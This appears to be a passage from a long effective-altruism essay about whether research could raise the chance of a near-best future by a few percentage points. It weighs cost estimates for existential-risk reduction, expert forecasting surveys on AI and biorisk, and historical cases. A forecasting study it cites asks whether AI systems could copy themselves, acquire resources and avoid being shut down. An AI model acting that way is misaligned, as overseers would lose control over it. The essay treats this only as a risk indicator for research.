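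The threshold model makes the claimed change look easiest to achieve, partly because 0.155 standard deviations sounds small, however hard that shift would be to produce. The chain model makes it look harder, because using it requires naming the treaty, the governments that would sign it and the reason it would matter. It is also the only one of the four models in which ordinary research could inform some of the inputs. Historians could study how often proposals by a few academics have ended up in treaties and how long those treaties lasted. But they could find no comparable cases for the last step, in which a clause decides whether the whole future is near-best. If that step's probability is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the twenty routes together add 0.3 points.

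## Published estimates for reducing existential risk as a comparison

None of these models includes a cost, and neither Bentham's Bulldog nor Forethought gives one for raising the probability of a near-best future. Several people who study existential risk have named a sum of money and the reduction in risk they would expect from spending it. Dividing the sum by the reduction gives a cost per basis point, or hundredth of a percentage point. The claimed 3-point shift is 300 basis points, so these figures give a rough idea of its cost if raising the probability of a near-best future costs as much per basis point as reducing existential risk.

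### A billion dollars for AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI would lower existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, or a tenth of a basis point. They say that no hard evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so they multiply two judgements. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century at 0.1% or more, and they think the money would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes:

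0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That makes the cost at most $10 billion per basis point. Both inputs are deliberately low, because Greaves and MacAskill want to show that the spending would do more good than buying bed nets against malaria even on cautious assumptions. The assumed risk is far below the 5% median in a survey of AI researchers that they cite. With a 5% risk and the same 1% success rate, the cost falls to $200 million per basis point, and with the 20% risk in MacAskill's later illustration it falls to $50 million. This 200-fold drop comes entirely from raising the assumed risk, with no new evidence about what the money would do.

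*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) uses the same number. It explicitly supposes that £1 billion could reduce the risk by 0.001%, in which case a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. A pound is worth more than a dollar, so the same reduction now costs more. That would be odd if the number were a measurement, but it doesn't matter for an illustration.

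### Asteroids and pandemics

Asteroids are the best-documented case. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the survey reduced extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100, or at most $20 trillion per basis point. The total risk from asteroids is much smaller than one basis point, so no one could buy a full basis point at that rate. Even this estimate assumes that a 10-kilometre asteroid would have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth.

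Greaves and colleagues also cite Matheny's 2007 estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve a one-in-a-million risk this century, at a price of $4 trillion per basis point. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie list the cost of Matheny's system as $1 billion and give its cost per year of life saved as about $2.50. The $20 billion figure is probably the right one. They assume that 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of future life are at stake, so halving the risk would save 8 billion years, and $20 billion divided by 8 billion is $2.50.

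Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that it would cost about $250 billion to keep every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards for a century. The World Bank expected such standards to prevent at least 20% of pandemics, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume they would reduce the risk of extinction from disease by only 1%. Their reason is that anyone trying to kill everyone would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical defences.

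They then estimate the risk itself in three ways. The first uses the median estimates of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, which were 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 and 0.05% for extinction from a natural one. The second starts from the chance that research on dangerous flu viruses causes a pandemic, and assumes each such pandemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". The third extrapolates the death tolls of wars and terrorist attacks to events that kill over 5 billion people, and assumes that a tenth of those end in extinction.

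The estimated cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point ranges from $125 billion to $1.6 quadrillion, depending on the method. The health programme and the assumed 1% relative cut in risk are the same throughout, so the difference comes entirely from the estimate of the original risk.

### Simulated ranges

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety research with preparing for a solar storm, cyber attack or other disaster that shuts down electricity and industry. They gave each input a range and ran simulations to estimate the share of the far future's potential gained per dollar. This measures expected value, so a basis point also includes improvements to futures in which humanity would have survived anyway.

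For AI safety, they assumed that $3 billion had already been spent, and their 90% range for the next dollar is equivalent to $20 million to $12.5 billion per basis point. The plan for industrial collapse would cost about $30 million and consists of a shortwave radio network with some 4,000 receivers, tested instructions for farming and finding safe water without machinery, and government planning. In one version of the model, the cost is between $33,000 and $250 million per basis point. The low end is strange because it implies that the plan would add about 9 percentage points to the value of the future, three times the shift that Bentham's Bulldog suggested for better futures.

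Several inputs to that version came from people at a 2018 effective altruism conference who had just heard a presentation on the subject. On average, they thought a global loss of industry would cost humanity 16% of its long-term potential. They chose from broad brackets, and Denkenberger and colleagues recorded every answer of 10–100% as about 30%. A second version, with Sandberg's own inputs, gives $12.5 million to $1 billion. The top of that range is 80 times the bottom, compared with about 8,000 times in the other version.

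The table puts all of these estimates in the same units.

| Estimate | Money | Reduction in basis points | Where the reduction comes from | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI | $1 billion | 0.1 | Assumed: 1% of an assumed risk of 0.1% | $10 billion |
| Greaves and colleagues, AI | £1 billion | 0.1 | Assumed outright | £10 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, asteroid survey | $71 million | 0.000004 | Calculated from astronomy and two assumptions | $20 trillion |
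| Matheny, asteroid deflection | $20 billion | 0.005 | Estimated halving of a one-in-a-million risk | $4 trillion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, conference survey | $250 billion | 0.05 to 2 | Elicited risk, assumed 1% cut | $125 billion to $5 trillion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, virus research | $250 billion | 0.00016 to 0.008 | Calculated risk with one arbitrary input, assumed 1% cut | $31 trillion to $1,600 trillion |
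| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, past death tolls | $250 billion | 0.005 to 0.014 | Extrapolated risk, assumed 1% cut | $18 trillion to $50 trillion |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, AI safety | Next $1 million after $3 billion | 0.00008 to 0.05 | Simulated, adapting earlier models | $20 million to $12.5 billion |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, industrial collapse, conference poll | $30 million | 0.12 to 900 | Simulated, partly from elicited inputs | $33,000 to $250 million |
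| Denkenberger and colleagues, industrial collapse, Sandberg's inputs | $50 million | 0.05 to 4 | Simulated from one author's judgement | $12.5 million to $1 billion |

None of the estimates in the table comes from observing that spending reduced the risk of extinction. The estimated cost of reducing risk is lowest for AI and industrial collapse, where people have the least data to constrain their guesses, and among the highest for asteroids. Part of that difference is real, since asteroids are a small risk, but nobody can tell how large that part is.

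Estimates for labour usually depend on a similar assumption. Suppose that a thousand people work on AI safety, that expanding the field to a hundred thousand would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, and that returns are logarithmic. One more person would then cut the risk by about 0.22 basis points. A 40-year career at $100,000 a year costs $4 million, so the cost is about $18 million per basis point. If the same expansion would cut the risk by only 1 percentage point, the cost per basis point is ten times as high, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

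For Flourishing, MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure is that one person could make a difference of at least one part in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. If that takes the same $4 million career, each basis point costs at most $400 million, and 300 basis points cost at most $120 billion.

#### What safety is worth

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what society should be willing to pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, assuming that nobody can halt AI development. Even with risks as low as those suggested by Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI doom, its model supports giving up at least 10% of consumption every year. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But the model compares a world with the risk to a world without it and assumes that the money would remove the risk, so it doesn't estimate what removing the risk would actually cost.

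Forethought's figure also measures what a reduction in risk is worth. From what Americans pay for their own safety, Forethought infers that a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of dying is worth over $1 trillion. That is more than $100 billion per basis point, far above most estimated costs of reducing risk from AI, which suggests that governments could justify much more spending on survival to voters. There is no similar public demand for improving the use of distant galaxies, so a programme to do that would have to be cheap enough for the few donors who care about it.

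### The budget for 300 basis points

At Greaves and MacAskill's cost per basis point, reducing existential risk by 300 basis points would cost $3 trillion. But they assume a total risk of only 10 basis points, so a reduction that large is impossible on their figures. The same reduction would cost $6 billion to $3.75 trillion using Denkenberger and colleagues' range for AI safety, and $37.5 trillion using the cheapest biosecurity estimate.

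A thousand people working for ten years at $100,000 a year each would cost about $1 billion. If their work added 3 percentage points to the chance of a near-best future, each basis point would cost about $3.3 million. This is six times cheaper than the optimistic end of the AI safety range and nearly 4,000 times cheaper than the pessimistic end.

Better futures could be cheaper than safety, because Flourishing has further to rise. With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, the shortfalls are 20 and 90 points. If greater neglectedness and lower tractability, each of which Forethought puts at a factor of 10 to 100, cancel out, a dollar buys

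90 / 20 = 4.5

times as many basis points of Flourishing as of Surviving. The AI safety range then becomes $4.4 million to $2.8 billion per basis point, and 300 basis points cost between $1.3 billion and $830 billion. If the factors don't cancel, the advantage could be as high as 45 or as low as 0.45. At the cheap end, the budget isn't far from what a thousand people would cost over ten years.

That result assumes a constant price, and the factors cancel only for the first dollar. Under logarithmic returns, the price rises in proportion to what people have already spent, so it rises fastest in a neglected field. At the optimistic end of the AI safety range, a doubling from $3 billion closes about 5% of the shortfall in Surviving. If Flourishing is ten times more neglected and ten times less tractable, people have spent the equivalent of $300 million on it, and each doubling adds about 47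 basis points. Adding 300 basis points then takes 6.4 doublings and about $25 billion, instead of the $1.3 billion it would take at a constant price. If both factors are 100, each doubling adds only 4.7 basis points, and adding 300 would take 64 doublings and more money than exists in the world. The price of the first basis point is the same in both cases. Lower tractability therefore weakens a claim about gaining 3 percentage points much more than a claim about where the next researcher should work.

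Assuming that the field starts with only ten people would understate the cost of the first basis points. Three years of their work would have cost about $3 million, a thousandth of the $3 billion that Denkenberger and colleagues assumed for AI safety. Forethought's guess about neglectedness implies that the fraction should be at least a hundredth.

The cost estimates for improving the odds of survival are also out of date. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the only major foundation focused on AI risk, and it spent under $30 million a year in that area. They warned that their argument depended on this neglect. AI safety has since attracted much more money and staff, so raising the probability of survival by another basis point probably costs more than it did in 2021, unless researchers have also found better ways to spend the money.

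### Which world gets saved

Reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) raises the chance of a near-best future by much less than one basis point. If humanity has a 10% chance of reaching such a future given survival, the increase is a tenth of a basis point. So if it costs $200 million to reduce existential risk by one basis point, it costs $2 billion to raise the chance of a near-best future by one basis point this way.

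Phil Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) gives a reason to think that even this cost estimate is too low. Perhaps people will become steadily more peaceful, or perhaps they will always be prone to fits of rage and keep fighting world wars. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, but a nuclear war is much more likely to destroy the violent kind, so someone who prevents one has probably saved a violent world. In the extreme case, where a violent future would be worse than none, the war would have prevented a worse outcome.

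Forethought's comparison of a well-run world with a badly run one is a milder version of the same argument. The badly run world has a 38% risk of catastrophe and the well-run one 2%, so expected Flourishing in worlds saved from catastrophe is 1.9% instead of 10%. If Flourishing comes almost entirely from near-best futures, the cost of raising the probability of a near-best future by one basis point through survival work rises from $2 billion to about $10.5 billion. Removing the whole 20% risk would add only 0.38 points to the value of the future, instead of the 2 points calculated from the averages, so on these numbers no survival budget could buy a 3-point shift.

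How far expected Flourishing falls depends on the threat and on why the world was in danger. Commenters on Trammell's post pointed out that many catastrophes would be accidents, which are weaker evidence about a society's character than wars are. Another commenter argued that behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, so a leader nearly starting a war this century is weak evidence about how people will behave for the next million years. Forethought's example holds only if the conditions behind today's risk persist and also shape the long-term future. That is more plausible if lock-in comes soon, while the same institutions are still in charge.

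Trammell added in a reply that some work has the opposite selection effect. Trying to persuade people to care about a wider circle of beings might reduce the risk of war, but only if the persuasion succeeds, so the worlds it saves would be disproportionately good.

### Worlds that research could tip

Research that raises Flourishing also succeeds in only some worlds, but Forethought sees no strong argument that those worlds are less likely to survive. In its two-state example, the effect of this selection would be small anyway. An extra point of Flourishing is worth 0.98 points in the well-run world and 0.62 in the badly run one, because those are the chances that anyone survives to benefit. The average is 0.8, so selection can raise or lower the value of the research by at most about 22%, whereas it lowers the value of a rescue by 81%. If governments adopt good proposals mainly in well-run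 worlds, selection slightly raises the value of the research.

A different kind of selection could be more serious. The worlds that research can tip into a near-best future may be ones that were going to be very good without it. Suppose that nine-tenths of the surviving futures that miss the near-best are worth nothing and the other tenth are worth 80%, so that their average value is 8%. Count a near-best future as 1. If research rescued a random selection of these futures, 3 extra points of near-best probability would be worth

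0.03 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.0276

or about 2.8 points of expected value. If it could tip only the futures that were nearly there, the same 3 points would be worth

0.03 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.006

or 0.6 points. The shift is the same size in both cases, but the second is worth about a fifth as much as the first, a fall almost as steep as the one in Forethought's rescue example.

Which case is closer to the truth depends on why futures fall short. If a single decision, such as whether a small group seizes permanent power, separates an excellent future from a worthless one, research that changes the decision gains nearly the full amount. The worlds it makes excellent are those where everything else was already going well. If outcomes instead form a continuous range, as *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes, many futures would be near-misses, and small improvements would mostly carry good futures over the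 90% line. Someone who expects this should find a 3-point shift more plausible but less valuable.

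## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Instead of building a model or working out a budget, a researcher can ask well-informed people how much they think an effort would achieve. Each person gives two conditional forecasts, one supposing that the effort goes ahead and one supposing that it doesn't. The shift is the difference between them:

Shift = P(near-best, if the effort goes ahead) − P(near-best, if it doesn't)

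Respondents can draw on anything they know, including routes to success that an estimate built from a chain of steps leaves out. Forecasting researchers have used surveys and tournaments to study epidemics and AI catastrophe, which are much easier to recognise than a near-best future. Their results give some idea of whether these methods could detect a shift of a few percentage points.

### Subtracting one uncertain answer from another

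Suppose that the error in each answer has a standard deviation of σ, and that the two errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

If the errors in the estimates with and without the research effort each have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and are unrelated, the difference between the estimates is uncertain by about 7 points, more than twice the size of a 3-point shift. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty falls to 1.6 points. So someone who can't tell whether the baseline is 5% or 15% might still give a useful estimate of the shift, as long as both answers are off by similar amounts in the same direction.

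Asking the same person both questions together helps, because most people will settle on one number and adjust it to get the other. But the adjustment may reflect the survey situation more than the evidence. For example, a respondent who has just read a description of a research programme may feel it would be rude to give the same number twice. Many people also round to the nearest 5%, so a 3-point shift becomes either 0 or 5 points.

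Researchers can avoid some of this by asking half the respondents about a world with the effort and the other half about a world without it. The errors in the two estimates are then no longer correlated, so the survey has to be much larger. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, each half needs about 200 people to bring the standard error of the gap down to 1.5 points. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If all 400 respondents formed their views by reading the same essays, any mistakes they took from those essays will remain in the average.

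### Epidemics with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, has come closest to measuring a shift in probability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then asked for the probability again under various assumptions about what large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could do and what safeguards were in place. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the experts.

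| Supposition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards are restrictions on AI models, to stop users from getting around their safety training, and a legal duty on companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. The shift is 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 percentage points a year, or about nine-tenths of the extra risk from AI. This is smaller than the 3 points Bentham's Bulldog had in mind, but it was probably easier to estimate. An expert only had to judge that the safeguards would stop most of the danger, whereas estimating a move from 10% to 13% means judging a change that closes about a thirtieth of the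 gap to certainty.

Subtracting one median from another can mislead, however, because the middle answers may come from different people. Suppose three experts put a risk at 1%, 2% and 6% without safeguards, and at 1%, 0.5% and 6% with them. The median falls from 2% to 1%, yet two of the three experts think the safeguards would not change the risk. A survey about a near-best future should therefore calculate the shift in each person's estimate before combining the shifts.

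The experts also assumed that companies and governments had adopted the safeguards, but nobody can assume that proposals for better futures will be adopted. Even if the experts were right about everything else, a campaign that raised the chance of the safeguards being adopted by 10 percentage points would reduce the annual risk by only 0.085 percentage points.

### Cause or clue

A respondent can understand "if the effort goes ahead" in two ways. They might imagine that someone adds the effort to the world and leaves everything else alone, or that they learn the effort has happened and update on whatever that implies. Only answers based on the first, causal reading measure how much the effort would shift the probability.

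When asked how likely an outcome would be if some event happened, most people seem to consider what the event would indicate rather than what it would cause. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues worked with 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, supposing that various events had happened by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from the participants' explanations that most had treated the events as clues to the level of risk. For instance, new AI regulation might reduce the risk, but it might also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough for politicians to act.

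The same confusion could produce a shift out of nothing in a survey about better futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be thoughtful, with a 14% chance of a near-best future, or careless, with a 6% chance. A thoughtful world has an 80% chance of mounting a large research effort and a careless one has a 20% chance, but the effort itself achieves nothing. Someone who hears that the effort is under way should put the chance of a near-best future at

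0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 6% = 12.4%

and someone who hears that it isn't should say 7.6%. Subtracting gives 4.8 points, more than the whole of the claimed shift. A careful survey would ask respondents to imagine that a donor decides whether to fund the effort by tossing a coin.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked directly only for the probability of catastrophe if an event happened. They worked out the probability if it didn't from each participant's other answers. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event, then

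P(U if not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U if C)) / (1 − P(C))

In one example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a particular event a 35% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 28% if it did. To be consistent, she must put the risk at 15.7% if the event doesn't happen, a gap of 12.3 points. If she had said 25% instead of 28%, the risk without the event would be 17.3% and the gap 7.7 points. A 3-point error in one answer therefore changes the gap by more than 4 points.

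For some of the events, which resemble the aims of a research or policy programme, the participants gave these median probabilities of catastrophe.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if it doesn't | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause in AI development for at least six months | 9% | 21.75% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
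| Widely accepted theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 2% | 23.82% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Intergovernmental AI safety body that includes the US and China | 17% | 22.22% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

For a pause, the gap is nearly 13 percentage points among the concerned and 0.01 points among the sceptics. The sceptics couldn't have given a large figure, because they thought there was hardly any risk to remove. If a panel on better futures mixed people who think a near-best future is moderately likely with people who think it almost impossible, the average estimated shift would depend mostly on how many of each the organisers invited.

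People may not even agree on the direction of an effect. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought catastrophe would be more likely, eight thought it would be less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Respondents could easily split in the same way over giving AI systems rights, and a small average shift would hide the split.

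### Looking for evidence that would settle it

A survey would be more informative if early evidence could bring people's long-run forecasts together, because the organisers could wait for that evidence and ask again. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for evidence of this kind. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Even so, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several participants attributed their changes to outside events, such as the political reaction to GPT-4.

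From about 250 ideas, the organisers and participants picked the questions about the years to 2030 that seemed most likely to change minds. The one that did most to close the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, under the aliases Blake and Yael, the numbers were as follows:

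- Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points.
- If testers found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points.
- If they didn't, Yael would come down to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points.

Blake and Yael's combined probability for the finding was about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the pair's expected disagreement would fall by about 1.2 points, to 21.48. Their calculation uses a logarithmic measure of disagreement, while weighting the two gaps by their probabilities gives a reduction of about 1 point. Either way, answering one of the best questions that 22 well-prepared people could find would leave about 95% of the disagreement.

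In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more structured way of finding such questions. They asked AI experts to draw up small networks of events, each chosen for how much it would reveal about a later one. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) uses some of the results to let anyone forecast whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and how that probability depends on four earlier indicators. Trees also make it easier to see where people disagree. As *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out, a reader can keep the structure of someone else's forecast and put in their own probabilities.

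Experts could make a tree for a near-best future too, with branches for space treaties, coups and the treatment of digital minds. It would probably resolve even less of the disagreement, because much of that disagreement is about what makes a future good. Two people who agreed on every event up to 2030 could still give baselines of 1% and 50% if one thought value rises in proportion to resources and the other thought it has a low upper limit.

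### Wording and time to think

The Forecasting Research Institute has also found that wording can change people's answers about very unlikely events by orders of magnitude. Someone who answers in whole percentages can't go below 1% without saying the event is impossible, but they might answer "one in 10,000" if asked for odds. This is less of a problem for a baseline of 10% than for the view that near-best futures are extremely rare, where the format of the question could largely determine the answer.

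Forecasts also depend on how long people think about them. In the project on AI risk, participants spent about ten minutes each on most questions and about an hour on a few. They answered quick and slow versions of a question about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. If that happened, the median concerned participant put the later risk of existential catastrophe at 37% in the quick version and 17% in the slow one. This group began the project at 25%, so the incidents raised its estimate in the quick version but lowered it in the slow one, perhaps because they would force governments to act. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.32% in the quick version to 1.3% in the slow one. Rosenberg and colleagues had only 11 people in each group, and some of the change may come from chance or differences in wording. Even so, a 20-point change between two versions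 of a question suggests that it would be hard to measure a 3-point difference this way.

### How accurate such forecasts have been

Most of the evidence that people can forecast well concerns political events within about two years. In one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. There is little evidence about longer periods. Open Philanthropy reviewed past long-range forecasts and found it hard to learn much from them, because many were too vague to judge and few came with probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a later study by Philip Tetlock and others in which experts did better than simple extrapolation from base rates over 25 years, at least on some kinds of question, but much worse than they had done over two years or less. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts about the next thousand years, or about how good those years will be.

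The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are mainly of historical interest. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so their short-term record gives little reason to prefer either group's extinction forecast.

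Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters especially. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that language models did much better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Similarly, most respondents in the 2025 study of epidemics thought AI wouldn't match the best team of virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. A panel that expects AI to develop slowly will also tend to overestimate how long researchers have to influence any lasting decisions about the future.

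#### A predicted difference and a measured one

In at least one case, forecasters predicted results with and without an intervention, and an experiment then measured both. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices in mid-2025. Everyone had access to the internet, and half could also use LLMs. Over eight weeks, the novices tried three core tasks in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices in each group would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

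| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The median forecaster was off by about 5 points for the internet-only group but by about 16 for the difference LLMs made. Asking for both figures together didn't cancel the errors, because the forecasters' main mistake was about what the LLMs would add. Similarly, respondents to a survey on better futures might estimate the baseline reasonably well but misjudge the value of research, especially if, like the virologists, they know the subject well and have never seen anyone attempt it this way.

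The trial was small. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 6. The experimenters would have needed about 1,200 people in each group to detect a rise from 6% to 9% reliably, even with a clear outcome, random assignment and results within two months.

Sixty-five of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the result. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates of the risk given various future trial results moved closer together. In the original survey, the middle half of the answers about outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Some of the later agreement may have come from seeing one another's forecasts, which can bring estimates closer together without making them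 more accurate.

### Polls on the value of the future

None of these forecasts concerns how good the future will be if humanity survives. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk came closer in a separate survey about long-term outcomes. The survey covered futures in which AI causes extinction, halves the population or pushes average self-rated well-being below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The two groups differed much more about the period before 2100, with medians of 35% and 7.6%.

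The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, which is surprising because their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed about 200-fold. This suggests that people who dismiss one kind of disaster may still expect the future to go badly in other ways. However, the survey only separates very bad futures from all others, so a common-sense utopia and a near-best future fall in the same category. People's ratings of their own lives also leave out farmed animals, as well as digital minds unless someone surveys them too.

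In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week with a poll, open to all its users, on whether extra work should go towards preventing extinction or towards increasing the value of futures in which humanity survives. The forum's users are unusually interested in the question, but they are self-selected and have often read the same authors, so their votes are not independent evidence.

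The bigger limitation is that a vote about priorities combines several judgements, which makes it hard to interpret. Someone might favour preventing extinction because they think survivors will probably do well anyway, or because they think a near-best future is unlikely and nobody can change that. Similarly, on the toy model's assumptions, someone could vote for work on better futures because it would raise the chance of a near-best future by 3 percentage points, or because it would raise it by 0.01 points and work on extinction would achieve even less.

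### Forecasts that someone could score

A forecasting tournament works because someone eventually checks the answers. Nobody alive today is likely to find out whether the future was near-best, since that depends on what civilisation does with the galaxies over billions of years. Even judges who could see the whole future would disagree about its value. And since the top of the scale varies from person to person, two forecasters could give different verdicts on the same future and both be correct.

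Even if everyone agreed on whether the future was near-best, that single outcome would provide almost no evidence about a 3-point shift. If one forecaster had said 10% and another 13%, a near-best future would favour the higher forecast by only 1.3 to 1, and any other future would favour the lower one by about 1.03 to 1. Telling the two apart reliably would take around 840 independent futures. Humanity will also either make the research effort or not, so one of each respondent's two forecasts (with and without the effort) can never be tested.

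Forecasters could instead predict nearer events that research might influence, such as whether a space treaty adopts a particular clause by 2035. If research raises the chance of adoption from 5% to 15%, and adoption raises the chance of a near-best future by 3 percentage points, as in the chain of steps, the research adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. If forecasters did well on similar questions about many treaties, that would give some reason to trust the 10-point change. The effect of adoption on the chance of a near-best future would remain a matter of judgement. Adoption would have to raise that chance by 30 points for the same research to add 3 points overall.

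Another option is to forecast what experts will think later. In the AI project, each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether the people it already trusted would change their minds. A survey could ask respondents to predict a named panel's estimate of the chance of a near-best future in 2035, with and without a large research effort. Someone could score the forecast for whichever condition came true, but the result would measure how much the research persuaded the panel. A thousand researchers might convince the panel that the chance is higher than it had thought, without raising the chance itself.

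*Improving judgments of existential risk* explores a way to reward careful answers without waiting for any outcome. In reciprocal scoring, skilled forecasters earn points by predicting one another's judgements. If each expects the others to work hard and look for the truth, each has a reason to do the same. This could help with questions on which forecasters share a good deal of evidence. For near-best futures, though, the safest prediction might be the one-in-ten figure that has circulated so far.

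Researchers could also copy the laboratory trial on a small scale. For example, they could send a model treaty clause to a randomly chosen half of a group of diplomats, and ask forecasters beforehand how many in each half would raise it at a meeting. This would give a clear result within a year or two, and would test whether people can predict the effect of research on better futures at one early step.

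## The historical record of deliberate efforts to change the future

Small groups of thinkers have tried to influence governments for centuries, and historians have studied some of the results. Bentham's Bulldog cites this history to argue that progress may come easily in a field so few people work on. His examples are the thinkers who planned early nuclear strategy; John Locke, who wrote about how democracies could develop; and Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* greatly influenced the debate about AI.

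These examples support his estimate only if history would have gone differently without the people in them, and if similar efforts succeed reasonably often. Historians disagree about how much difference the nuclear strategists and Locke made. Nobody seems to have counted the efforts that failed.

### Nuclear strategists and Locke

In the early Cold War, researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, developed theories of how to deter a nuclear attack. *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, a book chapter on the period, concludes that social scientists seldom drafted war plans but did affect strategy, mostly by supplying the concepts that presidents and senior officials used when they considered what nuclear weapons were good for in a confrontation. Thomas Schelling and others reputedly had so much influence that 1945 to 1961 became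 known as a golden age. The strategists then reached a dead end because they cared more about logical rigour and sophisticated methods than about the problems officials faced.

The historian Bruce Kuklick is more sceptical. According to a university review in Origins, his book *Blind Oracles* follows RAND's staff, academic specialists in foreign policy, and intellectuals who held office, such as George Kennan and Henry Kissinger. A reviewer for the Independent Institute thought the book demolished many cherished beliefs about how much academic thought matters to policymakers.

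This history is hard to judge partly because the strategists helped to write it. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that academic historians have neglected US nuclear policy, so hardly anyone has challenged an account that participants wrote decades ago. People who spent their careers advising governments may well overestimate how much advice matters. *Rethinking the Bomb* also argues that the leading theory of nuclear politics failed to explain important parts of US policy, including its nuclear strategy. The theory's main insight, that hardly any political aim is worth a thermonuclear war, was correct, but a president could have reached it without a theorist.

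Even if the strategists did matter, they had an advantage over researchers on better futures, because the Air Force had a large budget and urgently needed their answers, while no government is seeking a theory of how to divide up galaxies.

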